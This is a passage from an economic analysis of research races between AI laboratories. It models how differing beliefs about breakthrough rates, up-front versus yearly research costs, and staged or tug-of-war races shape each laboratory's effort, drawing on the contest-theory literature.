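The gap in effort is smaller than the fourfold gap in beliefs. The optimist's place in the race is worth 4.43, so a breakthrough today would add only 5.57. The pessimist would gain 9.03. Multiplying each gain by that laboratory's λ gives efforts of 1.11 and 0.45.

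The optimist works 21% less than it would against another optimist, because a pessimistic rival works less hard and the optimist can save money by easing off. The pessimist works 4% more than it would against another pessimist. The responses are so unequal because the pessimist's effort can vary only within a narrow range. It would exert 0.41 with no rival and would never exceed λV, which is 0.5, however hard its rival worked. The optimist's effort can range from 0.78 to 2.

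The size of the gap depends on how fast costs rise. If an effort of x cost x³/3 a year instead of x²/2, the last units of effort would be more expensive and the optimist's lead would narrow to 1.06 against 0.64.

The size of the loser's reward matters more, because it can change the direction of the response. Doraszelski also studies a race in which the loser can earn something by imitating the winner. He finds that a firm responds to a rival's extra effort by working harder if that reward is less than the value of staying in the race, and by easing off if it is more. Rivals who disagree put different values on staying in the race, so the same reward can reverse one side's response but not the other's. Suppose the loser gets 2. The optimist now exerts 1.00 and values the race at 5.02, while the pessimist exerts 0.41 and values it at 1.83. The pessimist would rather lose today than carry on,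 so it eases off if the optimist works harder. The optimist still works harder if the pessimist does.

### More intense than what?

Whether disagreement raises racing intensity depends on what the two laboratories would believe if they agreed. An obvious choice is a rate between 0.05 and 0.2, but there are several ways to average the two.

| How the laboratories split the difference | Shared λ | Racing intensity if they agree | Intensity when they disagree (1.57) |
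|---|---|---|---|
| Average the expected waits | 0.08 | 1.28 | 23% higher |
| Take the geometric mean of the rates | 0.1 | 1.54 | 2% higher |
| Take the arithmetic mean of the rates | 0.125 | 1.85 | 15% lower |

For a given total effort, the expected wait is proportional to 1/λ. Two forecasters who settle on the date halfway between theirs are therefore averaging 1/λ, which gives a lower rate than averaging λ. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.05 × 0.2, treats doubling and halving a rate as equally large changes. All three averages are valid, but someone who averages dates will conclude that disagreement makes the race much more intense, while someone who averages rates will conclude that it makes the race less intense.

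Two laboratories that agreed on a λ of about 0.102 would put in the same total effort as the mixed pair. This matching rate depends on the prize, so it is not always close to the geometric mean. If the prize is 1, the mixed pair's total effort is 12% above that of two laboratories at the geometric mean and 8% below that of two at the arithmetic mean. If the prize is 100, it is 1% above the first and 19% below the second. For a very small prize, neither laboratory's place in the race is worth much, so each one's effort is close to λV whatever the other does, and the total depends almost entirely on the arithmetic mean.

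Another comparison rearranges the same players instead of using averages. Two optimists and two pessimists run two separate races. Total effort across both races is 3.68 if each player faces someone with the same belief, and 3.13 if each optimist faces a pessimist. Mixing the beliefs lowers effort because the optimists no longer push each other to work harder, and the pessimists barely respond to their more active rivals.

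Teams can work the other way. *The Disagreement Dividend* (Bonomi, 2023) studies two colleagues who openly disagree about whether a technology works, and who each benefit from the other's success. In the simplest example, the optimist believes that effort e produces a breakthrough with probability e, and the sceptic believes that effort is wasted. There are two periods, and a breakthrough in the first would convince the sceptic to start working in the second. This gives the optimist a reason to work harder in the first period than he would alongside another optimist. A manager with two optimists and two sceptics therefore gets more output from two mixed teams than from a team of optimists and a team of sceptics.

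Bonomi also finds that a mixed team can produce more than two optimists do, but only if the benefit from a colleague's success is very strong. For example, if an optimist who ignored the sceptic would choose an effort of 0.4, his formula requires each colleague to value the other's breakthrough almost three times as highly as its own. Bonomi notes that the motive disappears when each side is worse off if the other succeeds, and that is the situation in a race.

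### What each side expects, and what happens

The optimist and the pessimist both know that total effort is 1.57. The optimist multiplies it by 0.2 to get a joint hazard of 0.31 a year, and so expects the breakthrough in 3.2 years on average. The pessimist multiplies it by 0.05 to get 0.078, and so expects to wait 12.8 years.

The two laboratories agree on the odds of winning only because the race has no deadline. Those odds are given by each laboratory's share of the total effort, a formula contest theorists call the Tullock success function. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) considers races with a deadline, after which a discovery earns nothing. If the prize lapsed after five years and neither laboratory changed its effort, the optimist would give itself a 56% chance of collecting the prize. The pessimist would give the optimist only 23%, because the pessimist thinks the prize will probably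 lapse before either laboratory makes the discovery.

If the true λ is 0.1, the average wait is 6.4 years, twice what the optimist expected and half what the pessimist expected. There is a 61% chance that the breakthrough hasn't come by the optimist's expected date, and a 14% chance that it hasn't come by the pessimist's. One such race would not settle the argument, since a wait of six years is not unusual under either belief.

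At the true rate, λ = 0.1, the optimist's prospects are worth 2.39 and the pessimist's 1.69. On average, the optimist will therefore do worse than the 4.43 it expected, and the pessimist better than the 0.97 it expected. If both had known the true rate, each would have expected 2.32. The optimist is slightly better off in the race with mistaken beliefs, but only because the pessimist puts in little effort. Against that same low effort, the optimist would have got 2.76 with an effort of 0.72.

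Together the two laboratories are worth 4.08 when they disagree and 4.65 when they both know the truth. Most of the loss comes from splitting the work unevenly. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so when one laboratory exerts 1.11 and the other 0.45, they spend 18% more a year than if each exerted 0.78, and the breakthrough comes no sooner.

Even two laboratories that knew the truth would race harder than is best for them jointly. Doraszelski works out what two firms would do to maximise their joint gain. In this example, each would exert an effort of 0.5, and they would wait ten years on average and together be worth 5. Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026) shows that this excess speed doesn't depend on a constant hazard. Identical firms in the paper can choose any pattern of breakthrough dates, with earlier dates costing more, and competition still makes breakthroughs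 come sooner than the firms would jointly choose. Rivals who disagree lose from racing too hard and also from dividing their effort unevenly.

### Converting the pessimist

A rival is more likely to see evidence that persuades it the other side was right than to adopt the average of their two beliefs. If the pessimist adopts the optimist's rate of 0.2, racing intensity rises from 1.57 to 2.81, an increase of 79%. About three quarters of the rise comes from the pessimist, whose effort goes from 0.45 to 1.40. The rest comes from the original optimist, whose effort goes from 1.11 back up to 1.40 because its rival is now trying harder.

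A partial conversion has a large effect too. If the pessimist moves only to 0.1, its effort rises to 0.81 and the total to 2.07. Converting the optimist to the pessimist's view would instead cut the total to 0.87.

Conversion brings the breakthrough forward whether or not the new belief is correct. If the true λ is 0.1, the average wait drops from 6.4 years to 3.6, although the technology is as hard as before. A forecast of early arrival can therefore speed up the breakthrough and still be too optimistic. After the conversion, both laboratories expect to wait only 1.8 years, half the true average.

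The optimist should want its rival to stay sceptical. By its own estimate, converting the rival would lower its chance of winning from 71% to 50% and the value of its place in the race from 4.43 to 2.98. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.45, about a seventh of the prize, to prevent this. In Bonomi's teams, the optimist works harder to win over the sceptic, but in a race it would keep its evidence to itself. The pessimist already knows the optimist's opinion and rejects it, so the optimist only has to hide evidence strong enough to change its rival's mind.

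In *winning arms races*, the essayist Gwern describes such a conversion in the competition over AGI. He imagines that an American developer shows off AGI in public, and that Xi Jinping then realises his mistake, declares a national emergency and begins a race that produces a Chinese AGI within about a year. In a race for a single prize, this conversion would come too late to matter. But Gwern argues that the first AGI might not end the race, and he asks what the winner would do with a year's lead. If the lead were worth little, V would be lower than the optimist supposed, and so would the effort given by the rule.

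China may already have had a smaller shock in early 2025, when DeepSeek became famous for its models. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement over what followed as a dialogue. The believer points out that within weeks DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The sceptic replies that the meetings signalled the end of the government's crackdown on technology companies, and that Beijing did not necessarily intend to fund DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI. The meetings fit either account, so spending would be a better test, since a convert's effort roughly triples in the example above.

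Even a real conversion might not produce a second player of the same kind. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese vision of AGI that has grown from the bottom up under a shortage of computing power and is gradually gaining influence among Beijing's top policymakers. It predicts that if Beijing does decide to race, it will not rush to build the system American laboratories have in mind. The jump from 1.57 to 2.81 depends on the convert pursuing the same breakthrough, for the same prize and at the same cost. If the Chinese government became optimistic about a different kind of AGI, the model would need a separate V and λ for it, and its success might not end the American race.

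## Choose how the research is paid for, because it can reverse the rival's response

In the race just solved, a laboratory that worked harder made its rival work harder too. That result depends on both laboratories paying for research year by year and stopping when somebody wins. If they instead pay for everything at the start, a more active rival usually makes a laboratory do less research.

### Paying at the start

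In Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for its research programme at the start and gets no refund, even if a rival wins soon after. A bigger programme has a higher hazard for as long as the race lasts. We can apply this to the earlier example of a laboratory that can go slowly or fast by changing only the costs. The prize is still 100, the discount rate 5%, and the two hazards 0.05 and 0.10. Going slowly now costs 10 at the start, and going fast costs 26.

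| | No rival | Slow rival | Fast rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 40.0 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Go fast | 40.7 | 24.0 | 14.0 |

When the laboratory paid by the year, it did better to go fast against a fast rival. Now speeding up costs an extra 16 whatever happens. Against a fast rival, it adds only 15 to the expected prize money, so the laboratory does better to go slowly. With a slow rival or none, speeding up adds 16.7, which is more than it costs. In equilibrium, one of two identical laboratories goes fast and the other slowly.

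In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay for as long as the race lasts. A firm's expected gain is the earlier W, (aV − c)/(a + b + r), minus an entry fee. The fee affects whether the firm enters, but not how hard it works afterwards. A faster rival increases the denominator, which shrinks the expected prize and the expected yearly bills by the same proportion, because the bills stop when the rival wins. In Loury's model, a faster rival shrinks the expected prize but doesn't change the bill.

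This difference explains why each firm invests less as rivals join in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. The first discovery still comes sooner with more firms, even in Loury's model. Lee and Wilde also overturned his finding that free entry leaves every firm with a research programme smaller than its most efficient size. His other two main conclusions, that each firm invests more than is best for society and that too many firms may enter, still hold in their model.

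The timing of payment makes a large difference in the report's running example, where the prize is 10, the discount rate is 5% and λ is 0.2 for everybody. If an effort of x costs x²/2 a year, going from two laboratories to four raises each one's effort from 1.40 to 1.73. If effort instead costs 5 per unit, paid at the start, going from two laboratories to four lowers each one's effort from 0.48 to 0.33. Total effort still rises in this second case, so the average wait falls from 5.2 years to 3.8.

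### Delay as a third contestant

Loury's firms agree about the technology, so the results for rivals who disagree are new calculations. Suppose effort costs c per unit at the start, and laboratory i applies its own rate λ_i to both sides. Its expected gain is the discounted value of its chance at the prize, minus the bill:

W_i = λ_i x_i V/(r + λ_i(x_i + x_j)) − c x_i

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by λ_i, and writing R_i for r/λ_i, gives

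W_i = x_i V/(R_i + x_i + x_j) − c x_i

The same formula describes a lottery. Laboratory i buys x_i tickets at price c each, its rival buys x_j, and R_i tickets belong to nobody. If one of those unowned tickets is drawn, nobody gets the prize. In the actual race somebody eventually wins, and the unowned tickets represent the value the prize loses to discounting before then.

Without R_i, the formula describes a Tullock contest, the standard model in contest theory, which economists apply to lawsuits, lobbying and election campaigns as well as research. Two laboratories that disagree about the technology disagree only about the number of unowned tickets in this lottery, which the optimist thinks is small and the pessimist thinks is large.

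One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by V(R_i + x_j)/(R_i + x_i + x_j)². The laboratory buys effort until that gain has fallen to c, so its best response is

x_i = √((V/c)(R_i + x_j)) − (R_i + x_j)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. As R_i + x_j grows from zero, the laboratory's effort rises, reaches a peak of V/4c, and then falls. It is still on the rising side if x_i is larger than R_i + x_j. Loury's condition is the same in terms of hazards: a firm responds to its rivals by working harder only if its own hazard exceeds their combined hazard plus the discount rate. Two laboratories making equal efforts can't meet that condition, so near parity their efforts are strategic substitutes. A laboratory works harder in response only if it is already doing much more than its rival.

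R_i enters the best response in the same way as x_j, so becoming more optimistic has the same effect on a laboratory as facing a less active rival. When the two laboratories' efforts are close, more optimism raises a laboratory's effort. But a laboratory doing far more than its rival reduces its effort as it becomes more optimistic, because it expects to collect most of the prize's value anyway. In the race with yearly payments, a higher λ always raised a laboratory's effort.

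The shape of the cost curve doesn't cause this reversal. An up-front cost doesn't depend on the rival's effort, so the condition for working harder in response is the same for any cost curve.

### An optimist who deters a pessimist

In the last section's example, the optimist's λ was 0.2, the pessimist's was 0.05 and the discount rate was 5%, so R is 0.25 for the optimist and 1 for the pessimist. With a prize of 10 and an up-front cost of 5 per unit, V/c is 2.

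| Beliefs about λ | Effort of each | Racing intensity | Value of the race to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Both 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.57 |
| Optimist 0.2, pessimist 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.23 | 0.73 | 2.59 and 0.18 |

The optimist now deters the pessimist, which exerts 25% less effort than it would against another pessimist, whereas it exerted 4% more when the laboratories paid by the year. The optimist exerts 4% more effort than it would against another optimist, whereas under yearly payment it exerted 21% less. The optimist's effort is almost exactly at its peak of V/4c, where it hardly responds to small changes in the pessimist's effort. The pessimist cuts its effort by about 0.42 units for each extra unit from the optimist.

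Part of the pessimist's retreat comes from the constant price of effort. If an effort of x cost 5x² at the start instead of 5x, the pessimist would retreat only from 0.42 to 0.41. With a constant price, a slightly less attractive prize could drive it out altogether. Against another pessimist, it would do some research as long as V/c was above 1, but against the optimist V/c would have to be above 1.33. Between those two figures, the optimist races alone because the pessimist expects it to work hard, even though the pessimist thinks the optimist's forecast is wrong.

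When laboratories pay at the start, disagreement also lowers racing intensity under every comparison used earlier, because the pessimist withdraws and the optimist doesn't make up for the lost effort. The mixed pair's total effort is 10% below that of two laboratories that both expect the average of the pair's waits, 15% below that of two at the geometric mean of the rates, and 19% below that of two at the arithmetic mean. Under yearly payment, the mixed pair's effort was 23% higher by the first comparison and 2% higher by the second. The gaps under upfront payment depend on the size of the prize, and all three would be about 1% or less if V/c were 10 instead of 2.

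Converting the pessimist to the optimist's rate also has a smaller effect, raising total effort by 31%, compared with 79% when the rivals paid by the year. The former pessimist doubles its effort, but the original optimist slightly reduces its own instead of increasing it too.

When laboratories pay for research in advance, disagreement about the technology matters least if they are patient. With no discounting, R is zero for both, so each exerts effort V/4c whatever it believes about λ. Each cares only about who will win, and the optimist and pessimist agree on that. At a discount rate of 1%, their efforts in the example are 0.50 and 0.48. If they pay yearly instead, their efforts at the same rate are 0.98 and 0.42, because each extra year of waiting adds another year of costs.

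### Thinking oneself the better laboratory

Contest theorists have paid more attention to disagreement about ability. Suppose a laboratory believes its own effort is f times as productive as its rivals', when in truth all are equally good. Leave delay out for now. If the laboratory gives itself a chance P of winning, one more unit of effort raises that chance by P(1 − P)/x, so its best effort is

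x = (V/c) × P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and small when P is near zero or one. Extra effort therefore seems most worthwhile to a laboratory that thinks the race is evenly balanced. A laboratory that is almost sure of winning or losing has little reason to add effort.

Two equally good laboratories with accurate beliefs each give themselves an even chance of winning. If each comes to think it is twice as productive as the other, each gives itself two chances in three. P(1 − P) then falls from 0.25 to 0.22, so with V/c at 2, effort falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

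*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) proves this for a broad class of two-player contests in which the players openly disagree about their abilities. If they are equally able and both overconfident, the more overconfident one works less and is more likely to lose. Making either of them more overconfident lowers both efforts. A player that becomes more overconfident thinks it can win with less effort, and its rival, expecting this, works less too. In the example, if one laboratory has an f of 2 and the other is accurate, the first exerts an effort of 0.46 and the second just under 0.50.

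That is why the more confident player does not always work harder. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, find that a player with low or high confidence works less than its rival, while one with intermediate confidence works more. In the lottery contest, a laboratory works harder than an equally able rival with an f of 2 if its own f is between one half and 2.

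With more than two players, overconfidence can raise effort. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025), a later version of the first paper, shows that when n equally able players share the same f, making them all more overconfident raises everybody's effort if f is below n − 1 and lowers it if f is above. This is because a player's effort is highest when it thinks it has an even chance of winning. Four laboratories with accurate beliefs each put their chance at one in four. If each thinks itself twice as productive as the others, its estimate rises to two in five, and with V/c at 2 its effort rises from 0.38 to 0.48. At an f of 3, each thinks it has an even chance, and further overconfidence lowers its effort.

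Even mild overconfidence can lead players in a crowded contest to spend as much in total as the prize is worth. With five players in the simplest version, this happens at an f of about 1.53, when each player thinks it has a 28% chance of winning and the true chance is 20%. If they are somewhat more overconfident, they spend more than the prize is worth, which accurate players never do in this contest. Overconfidence also attracts more entrants, and Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that overconfident players can drive out accurate ones. By their formula, five players with an f of 3 are enough to keep accurate players of equal ability out of the simplest contest.

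Another exception to the two-player result is a weaker player that correctly expects to lose more often than not. Extra confidence moves its estimated chance of winning closer to even and makes it work harder. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that the stronger player then works harder too. In *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2026) study a two-stage contest with an overconfident newcomer who is unsure of its ability. Winning the first stage makes the newcomer more overconfident if it was unlikely to be very able, and less overconfident otherwise. Its overconfidence can raise its effort in both stages.

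These results apply to players who overrate what their effort achieves. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris note that earlier work by Ludwig and colleagues instead modelled overconfidence as underestimating the cost of effort, and found that the overconfident player works harder while its accurate rival works less. A laboratory that says it can outpace its competitors might be making either mistake, so a modeller should find out whether it expects better results from the same spending or the same results for less money.

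Putting delay back into the model can reverse the two-player result, because delay lowers the value of each laboratory's chance of winning, as an extra contestant would. Take two laboratories with a true λ of 0.1, a V/c of 2 and a discount rate of 5%. Although they have equal chances of winning, the value each expects to lose by waiting lowers the discounted equivalent of P to 0.32. If each believes its own λ is double the true value, that figure rises to 0.5 and its effort rises from 0.43 to 0.50. At a discount rate of 1%, delay matters much less, and the same overconfidence lowers each laboratory's effort from 0.50 to 0.47.

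### The same confidence with yearly bills

When a laboratory pays for its research yearly, overconfidence about its ability makes it work harder at any discount rate. In the earlier race, the prize is 10, the discount rate is 5% and the yearly cost is x²/2. If two laboratories correctly believe that λ is 0.1 for both of them, each exerts an effort of 0.77. If each believes that its own λ is 0.2 and its rival's is 0.1, each exerts about 1.18.

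Effort in that race equals λ(V − W), so doubling a laboratory's own λ would double its effort if W stayed the same. But an overconfident laboratory also values its place in the race more highly, so W rises from 2.32 to 4.12 and V − W falls by about a quarter. Its effort therefore rises by about half.

The two ways of paying are easiest to compare without discounting. Doubling one's own λ then raises each laboratory's effort from 0.67 to 1.00 if they pay by the year, but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.44 if they pay at the start. In both cases, the laboratory is more confident of winning. With yearly payment, it also expects its extra effort to end the race sooner, so that it pays for less time.

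At a 5% discount rate, overconfidence also brings the breakthrough forward in the yearly race. With the true λ still at 0.1, the average wait falls from 6.5 years to 4.3. Each laboratory expects to wait only 2.8 years because it overestimates its own progress.

### Which AI costs can a laboratory still avoid?

Gilbert (2006) argues in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that the important thing is to know which of the many models of research competition suits each market. Each of the two models here fits part of the spending on AI research. Loury's is the better fit for a data centre, because a company largely commits itself in advance, when it orders the chips, arranges the power supply and starts building. It can't recover most of that money if a rival makes the breakthrough a month after the centre opens. Salaries and the cost of running experiments are closer to Lee and Wilde's yearly costs,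 because the company can stop paying them when the race ends.

Payment dates don't always show whether a cost is up-front. A company that signs a long contract to rent computing power has made an up-front commitment, even if it pays monthly. A company that builds its own data centre can recover part of the cost if it would still have paying customers for the machines after losing the race, and that part doesn't belong in c. Chips also age, so if the race lasts long enough that the company has to replace them several times, it can reconsider whether to continue at each replacement, and the cost becomes more like a yearly one.

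A laboratory with both up-front and yearly costs can respond to a rival's extra effort by working harder or by easing off. Suppose effort x costs cx up front and x²/2 a year after that. Let G be the laboratory's expected gain after yearly costs but before the up-front cost. The laboratory works harder if G is larger than c(R_i + x_i + x_j) and eases off if G is smaller.

If the prize is 10 and c is 1.5, the same optimist exerts an effort of 0.70 and the same pessimist 0.30. Each expects to pay about half its total costs at the start, yet they respond to each other in opposite ways. The optimist would work harder if the pessimist did, because its G of 4.6 is above its threshold of 1.9. The pessimist would ease off if the optimist worked harder, because its G of 1.0 is below its threshold of 3.0. A modeller who assumed only one kind of cost would get one of these responses wrong.

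Whether a laboratory responds to a rival's increased effort by doing more or less research depends on how it pays for that research. If a rival doubles its research effort, a company that has already built its data centres can treat their cost as spent. Its remaining costs are mostly yearly, which gives it a reason to run more experiments. A sceptical company that has yet to build still faces the full cost, so the same news may lead it to build less or stay out.

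## Add stages while the rivals still agree

In the races so far, neither laboratory could be ahead, because past work doesn't change the odds in a memoryless search. In practice, laboratories build up intermediate results, skilled staff and working equipment, and one usually has more than the other. Economists have modeled such leads mainly by dividing the project into stages or by letting a laboratory's hazard rate rise with its accumulated knowledge. The choice between these methods can determine whether the laboratory that is behind slows down or works harder. This section assumes that the laboratories agree about λ, in order to isolate the effect of a lead.

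### When a small head start is enough

In Fudenberg and colleagues' race with experience, the firm that starts second quits at once, however small its rival's head start. They call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. It requires that both firms expect a loss if neither ever quits, that one firm could profit from doing the research alone, and that each can see how much experience the other has.

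The laggard quits even if it is almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery first, because the gap in experience never closes and the laggard can't become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues call it leapfrogging when a laggard moves ahead in expected progress, rather than winning by luck from behind. If leapfrogging is possible, the laggard may have a reason to stay.

Dividing the project into stages makes leapfrogging possible. In an invented example with two stages, a firm completes the stage it is working on at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. The first stage costs 3.5 a year and the second costs 4. The prize is 100 and the discount rate is 5%. A firm alone in the second stage expects to gain 40, while two firms in that stage expect to gain 24 each.

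Suppose one firm finishes the first stage before the other. The firm left behind would have to pay 3.5 a year for a 10% yearly chance of reaching a position worth 24. That chance is worth only 2.4 a year, so the firm quits, and the first success decides the race. While both firms are still working on the first stage, each pays 3.5 a year for a 10% yearly chance of having the second stage to itself. That chance is worth 4 a year, so both stay in. Each expects to gain 2, but would expect to lose 2.3 if neither ever quit.

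Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a project in which experience raises the hazard in the first stage but not in the second. Depending on the costs and hazards, the firm that started later quits immediately, quits after a certain time, or stays in unless its rival finishes the first stage early. Overtaking becomes less valuable to the later starter as time passes. Early on, an overtaken leader would quit and leave the second stage to its rival, but later it would have enough first-stage experience to carry on and probably reach the second stage too.

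Secrecy can also let a laggard leapfrog the leader. In another example, Fudenberg and colleagues assume that research involves no luck. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins, and in each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. Neither firm sees the other's latest move until the period is over, so a laggard one step behind may catch up before the leader can react. A laggard two or more steps behind can't catch up this way, so it quits.

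Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 4. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If the leader were sure that the laggard would quit, it would take one step. But then the laggard could take two steps, tie, and win half the time. If the leader were sure that the laggard would take two steps, it would do the same and win outright, since the firm that has gone further gets the prize. So each firm has to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the leader takes one step with probability 0.8 and two steps otherwise, while the laggard takes two steps with probability 0.6 and quits otherwise. The leader expects to gain 6 and the laggard nothing.

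If the firms could observe each other twice as often, the largest gap at which the laggard still competed would halve. As the delay between observations shrinks towards zero, ε-preemption returns. A bigger prize makes level firms work at full speed for longer, but it doesn't bring a laggard two steps behind back into the race.

### Working backwards through two stages

A laboratory that can vary its effort smoothly slows down rather than quits when falling behind discourages it, because a little effort costs almost nothing. The new calculations below use the earlier race with yearly payments, but divide the breakthrough into two memoryless stages. As before, an effort of x costs x²/2 a year, the prize is 10, the discount rate is 5% and λ is 0.1 for both laboratories.

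In the race for one breakthrough, effort was λ(V − W), because a success replaced a race worth W with a prize worth V. With stages, a success may only move the laboratory to a better position, so the rule becomes

effort = λ × (value after a success − value now)

A second equation gives the value now. In a position worth W, the laboratory succeeds with probability λx a year and its rival succeeds with probability λy. By the effort rule, its gain from a success is x/λ, so it expects to gain x² a year from its own research. After paying x²/2 for that research, it keeps x²/2. It also expects to lose something to its rival's progress. What remains must equal the yearly return on W at the discount rate:

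rW = x²/2 − λy × (value now − value after the rival's success)

We solve the race backwards, from its last position to its start. When each laboratory needs one more success, the race is the same as the race for a single breakthrough, which is worth 2.32 to each of them. We use that value to solve the position in which the leader needs one success and the laggard needs two, because the next success either ends the race or brings the laboratories level.

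| Successes still needed | Effort | Racing intensity | Value of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 0.77 each | 1.54 | 2.32 each |
| Leader one, laggard two | 0.64 and 0.21 | 0.85 | 3.58 and 0.20 |
| Two each | 0.30 each | 0.59 | 0.62 each |

The leader exerts three times the laggard's effort because it has more to gain from its next success. That success would win it the prize, a gain of 10 − 3.58, or 6.42, while the laggard's would only make the laboratories level, a gain of about 2.1. Multiplying each gain by λ gives efforts of 0.64 and 0.21. Although the leader is only one success ahead, it has an 88% chance of winning.

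*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race. The leader does more research than the laggard, and both increase their effort if the laggard catches up. In the table, catching up raises the leader's effort from 0.64 to 0.77 and more than triples the laggard's.

Much of the gap in effort would exist without a rival. A laboratory with no competitor would exert effort of 0.29 with two stages left and 0.62 with one, because a nearer prize loses less of its value to delay. Economists call this the pure progress effect. Competition lowers the laggard's effort from 0.29 to 0.21 and raises the leader's only from 0.62 to 0.64. Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a starker result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and any effect the rival has on its behaviour is limited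 to the first stage.

In a longer race, the laggard becomes more discouraged as the gap grows. A laggard that needs three successes when the leader needs one exerts an effort of only 0.02.

Grossman and Shapiro also analysed licensing, in which the leader shares its intermediate result with the laggard. In the example, sharing would turn a one-stage lead into a level race. It would lower the value of the leader's position by 1.26 and raise the laggard's by 2.13, so any fee between those amounts would leave both better off. The deal would also raise racing intensity by 80%. Both can gain because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so two laboratories can do the last stage faster and more cheaply than a leader working nearly alone.

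### The tug-of-war

A rival that falls behind in the staged race keeps its progress, and each further success brings it closer to the finish. In a tug-of-war, a success by one side cancels a success by the other, and the race ends only when one side is far enough ahead. The tug-of-war may better describe competition between two companies if the reward goes to whichever develops a clearly superior product. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) compares the tug-of-war to the conflict between rival rulers at the time of the Crusades, who captured fortresses from one another until one of them had none left.

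Suppose a laboratory needs a lead of two to win, with the same prize, discount rate, cost and λ. The laboratories can now return to an earlier position, so the positions can no longer be solved one at a time from the end. One way to solve them together is to guess the value of being level, use it to calculate the values of being ahead and behind, then use those to correct the guess, repeating until it stops changing.

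| Position | Effort | Racing intensity | Value of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.31 each | 0.61 | 0.59 each |
| One side ahead by one | 0.63 and 0.06 | 0.69 | 3.66 and 0.01 |

In the tug-of-war, the leader makes about the same effort as in the two-stage race, but the laggard makes less than a third as much. A success in the two-stage race would put the laggard level with its rival and one stage from the prize, a position worth 2.32. In the tug-of-war, a success only returns the laggard to the start, a position worth 0.59, and it would still need to get two successes ahead to win. The side that succeeds first wins 96% of the time.

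Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, were the first to analyse a research race as a tug-of-war. They found that the leader works harder than the laggard and that efforts increase as the gap closes. In the related race where each side has its own distance to cover, they found that these results hold only under certain conditions.

The numerical example gives the same result for the leader and the laggard, but racing intensity is slightly higher when one side is ahead than when they are level. Discounting causes this difference because the leader is one success from the prize and, at a discount rate of 5%, has a lot to gain from collecting it sooner. Without discounting, each side's effort is 0.38 when they are level. When one side leads by one success, the leader's effort stays at 0.38 and the laggard's falls to 0.19, so intensity falls from 0.76 to 0.57.

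If winning takes a lead of three and there is no discounting, the leader eventually slows down too:

| Leader ahead by | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Two | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A leader two stages ahead is almost certain to win. It has less to gain from another success, and its discouraged rival is unlikely to take the lead back.

In the two-stage race, the rivals' combined effort is highest when they are level and each needs one more success. When they are level at the start and each needs two, their combined effort is lower than that of a leader and a laggard later, because the prize is still a long way off. Among positions equally close to the finish, level rivals work hardest if discounting is not too strong.

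Konrad and Kovenock show how much discouragement a lead can cause when luck plays no part. Each round of their tug-of-war is an all-pay auction, in which both sides pay what they bid and the higher bid wins. If two equally strong players start level, they fight one expensive round, and the winner then goes on to victory unopposed.

With a prize of 10, a required lead of two and a discount factor of 0.95 per round, winning the level round is worth 9.0, because the winner still has to wait for the prize. Each player spends 4.5 on average for an even chance at that 9.0, so each expects to gain nothing. A laggard can win the war only by getting back to level and fighting that round again. Since it expects no gain from that round, it spends nothing to catch up. In the calculations for laboratories, where success depends partly on luck, the laggard still makes a small effort because its first few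 hours of research cost almost nothing and might succeed.

This extreme result depends on the players being almost equally strong. With the discount factor still at 0.95, a player that values the prize at least 11% more than its rival wins unopposed from a level start. A player that finds the same effort less burdensome has the same kind of advantage. As the players become more patient, strength matters more relative to distance. A slightly stronger player can then start well behind and still win unopposed, unless its rival is just one round from victory. Konrad and Kovenock therefore find that a tug-of-war often wastes less effort than a single all-pay auction for the same prize. The players compete hard only in one or two positions, which Konrad and Kovenock call tipping states, and many contests never pass through them.

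### When the laggard works harder

In Doraszelski (2003), *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, the laggard often does more research than the leader. A firm's hazard in that race comes partly from what it does today and partly from its stock of past work:

hazard = λx + γz^ψ

Here x is current effort and z is accumulated knowledge. The number γ measures how useful that knowledge is, and ψ determines whether each extra unit adds more or less than the last. Effort adds to knowledge, which may also shrink as staff leave or forget. If γ is zero, the race is memoryless again.

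A firm makes an effort because it might succeed today and because what it learns could help it succeed later. But the more it already knows, the better its chance of succeeding without further work, so it can do less. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. It opposes the pure progress effect, which makes a firm work harder as it approaches the finish.

In the running example's race for one breakthrough, ignoring further learning, each laboratory exerts 0.77. If one laboratory's past work gives it an extra hazard of 0.1 a year at no further cost, it cuts its effort to 0.51, while its rival raises its own to 0.83. The laboratory with the head start still wins 65% of the time. If its past work instead doubles the λ of its current effort, it exerts 1.10 and its rival exerts 0.86. The leader's knowledge replaces effort in the first case and makes effort more productive in the second.

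Doraszelski solved the full race on a computer for 1,458 combinations of prizes, costs, hazards and rates of forgetting, then excluded a few per cent because of numerical problems. In the half of the combinations where each unit of knowledge adds equally to the hazard (ψ = 1), the laggard always spends more than the leader. The laggard also spends more in an example with diminishing returns to knowledge (ψ = ½).

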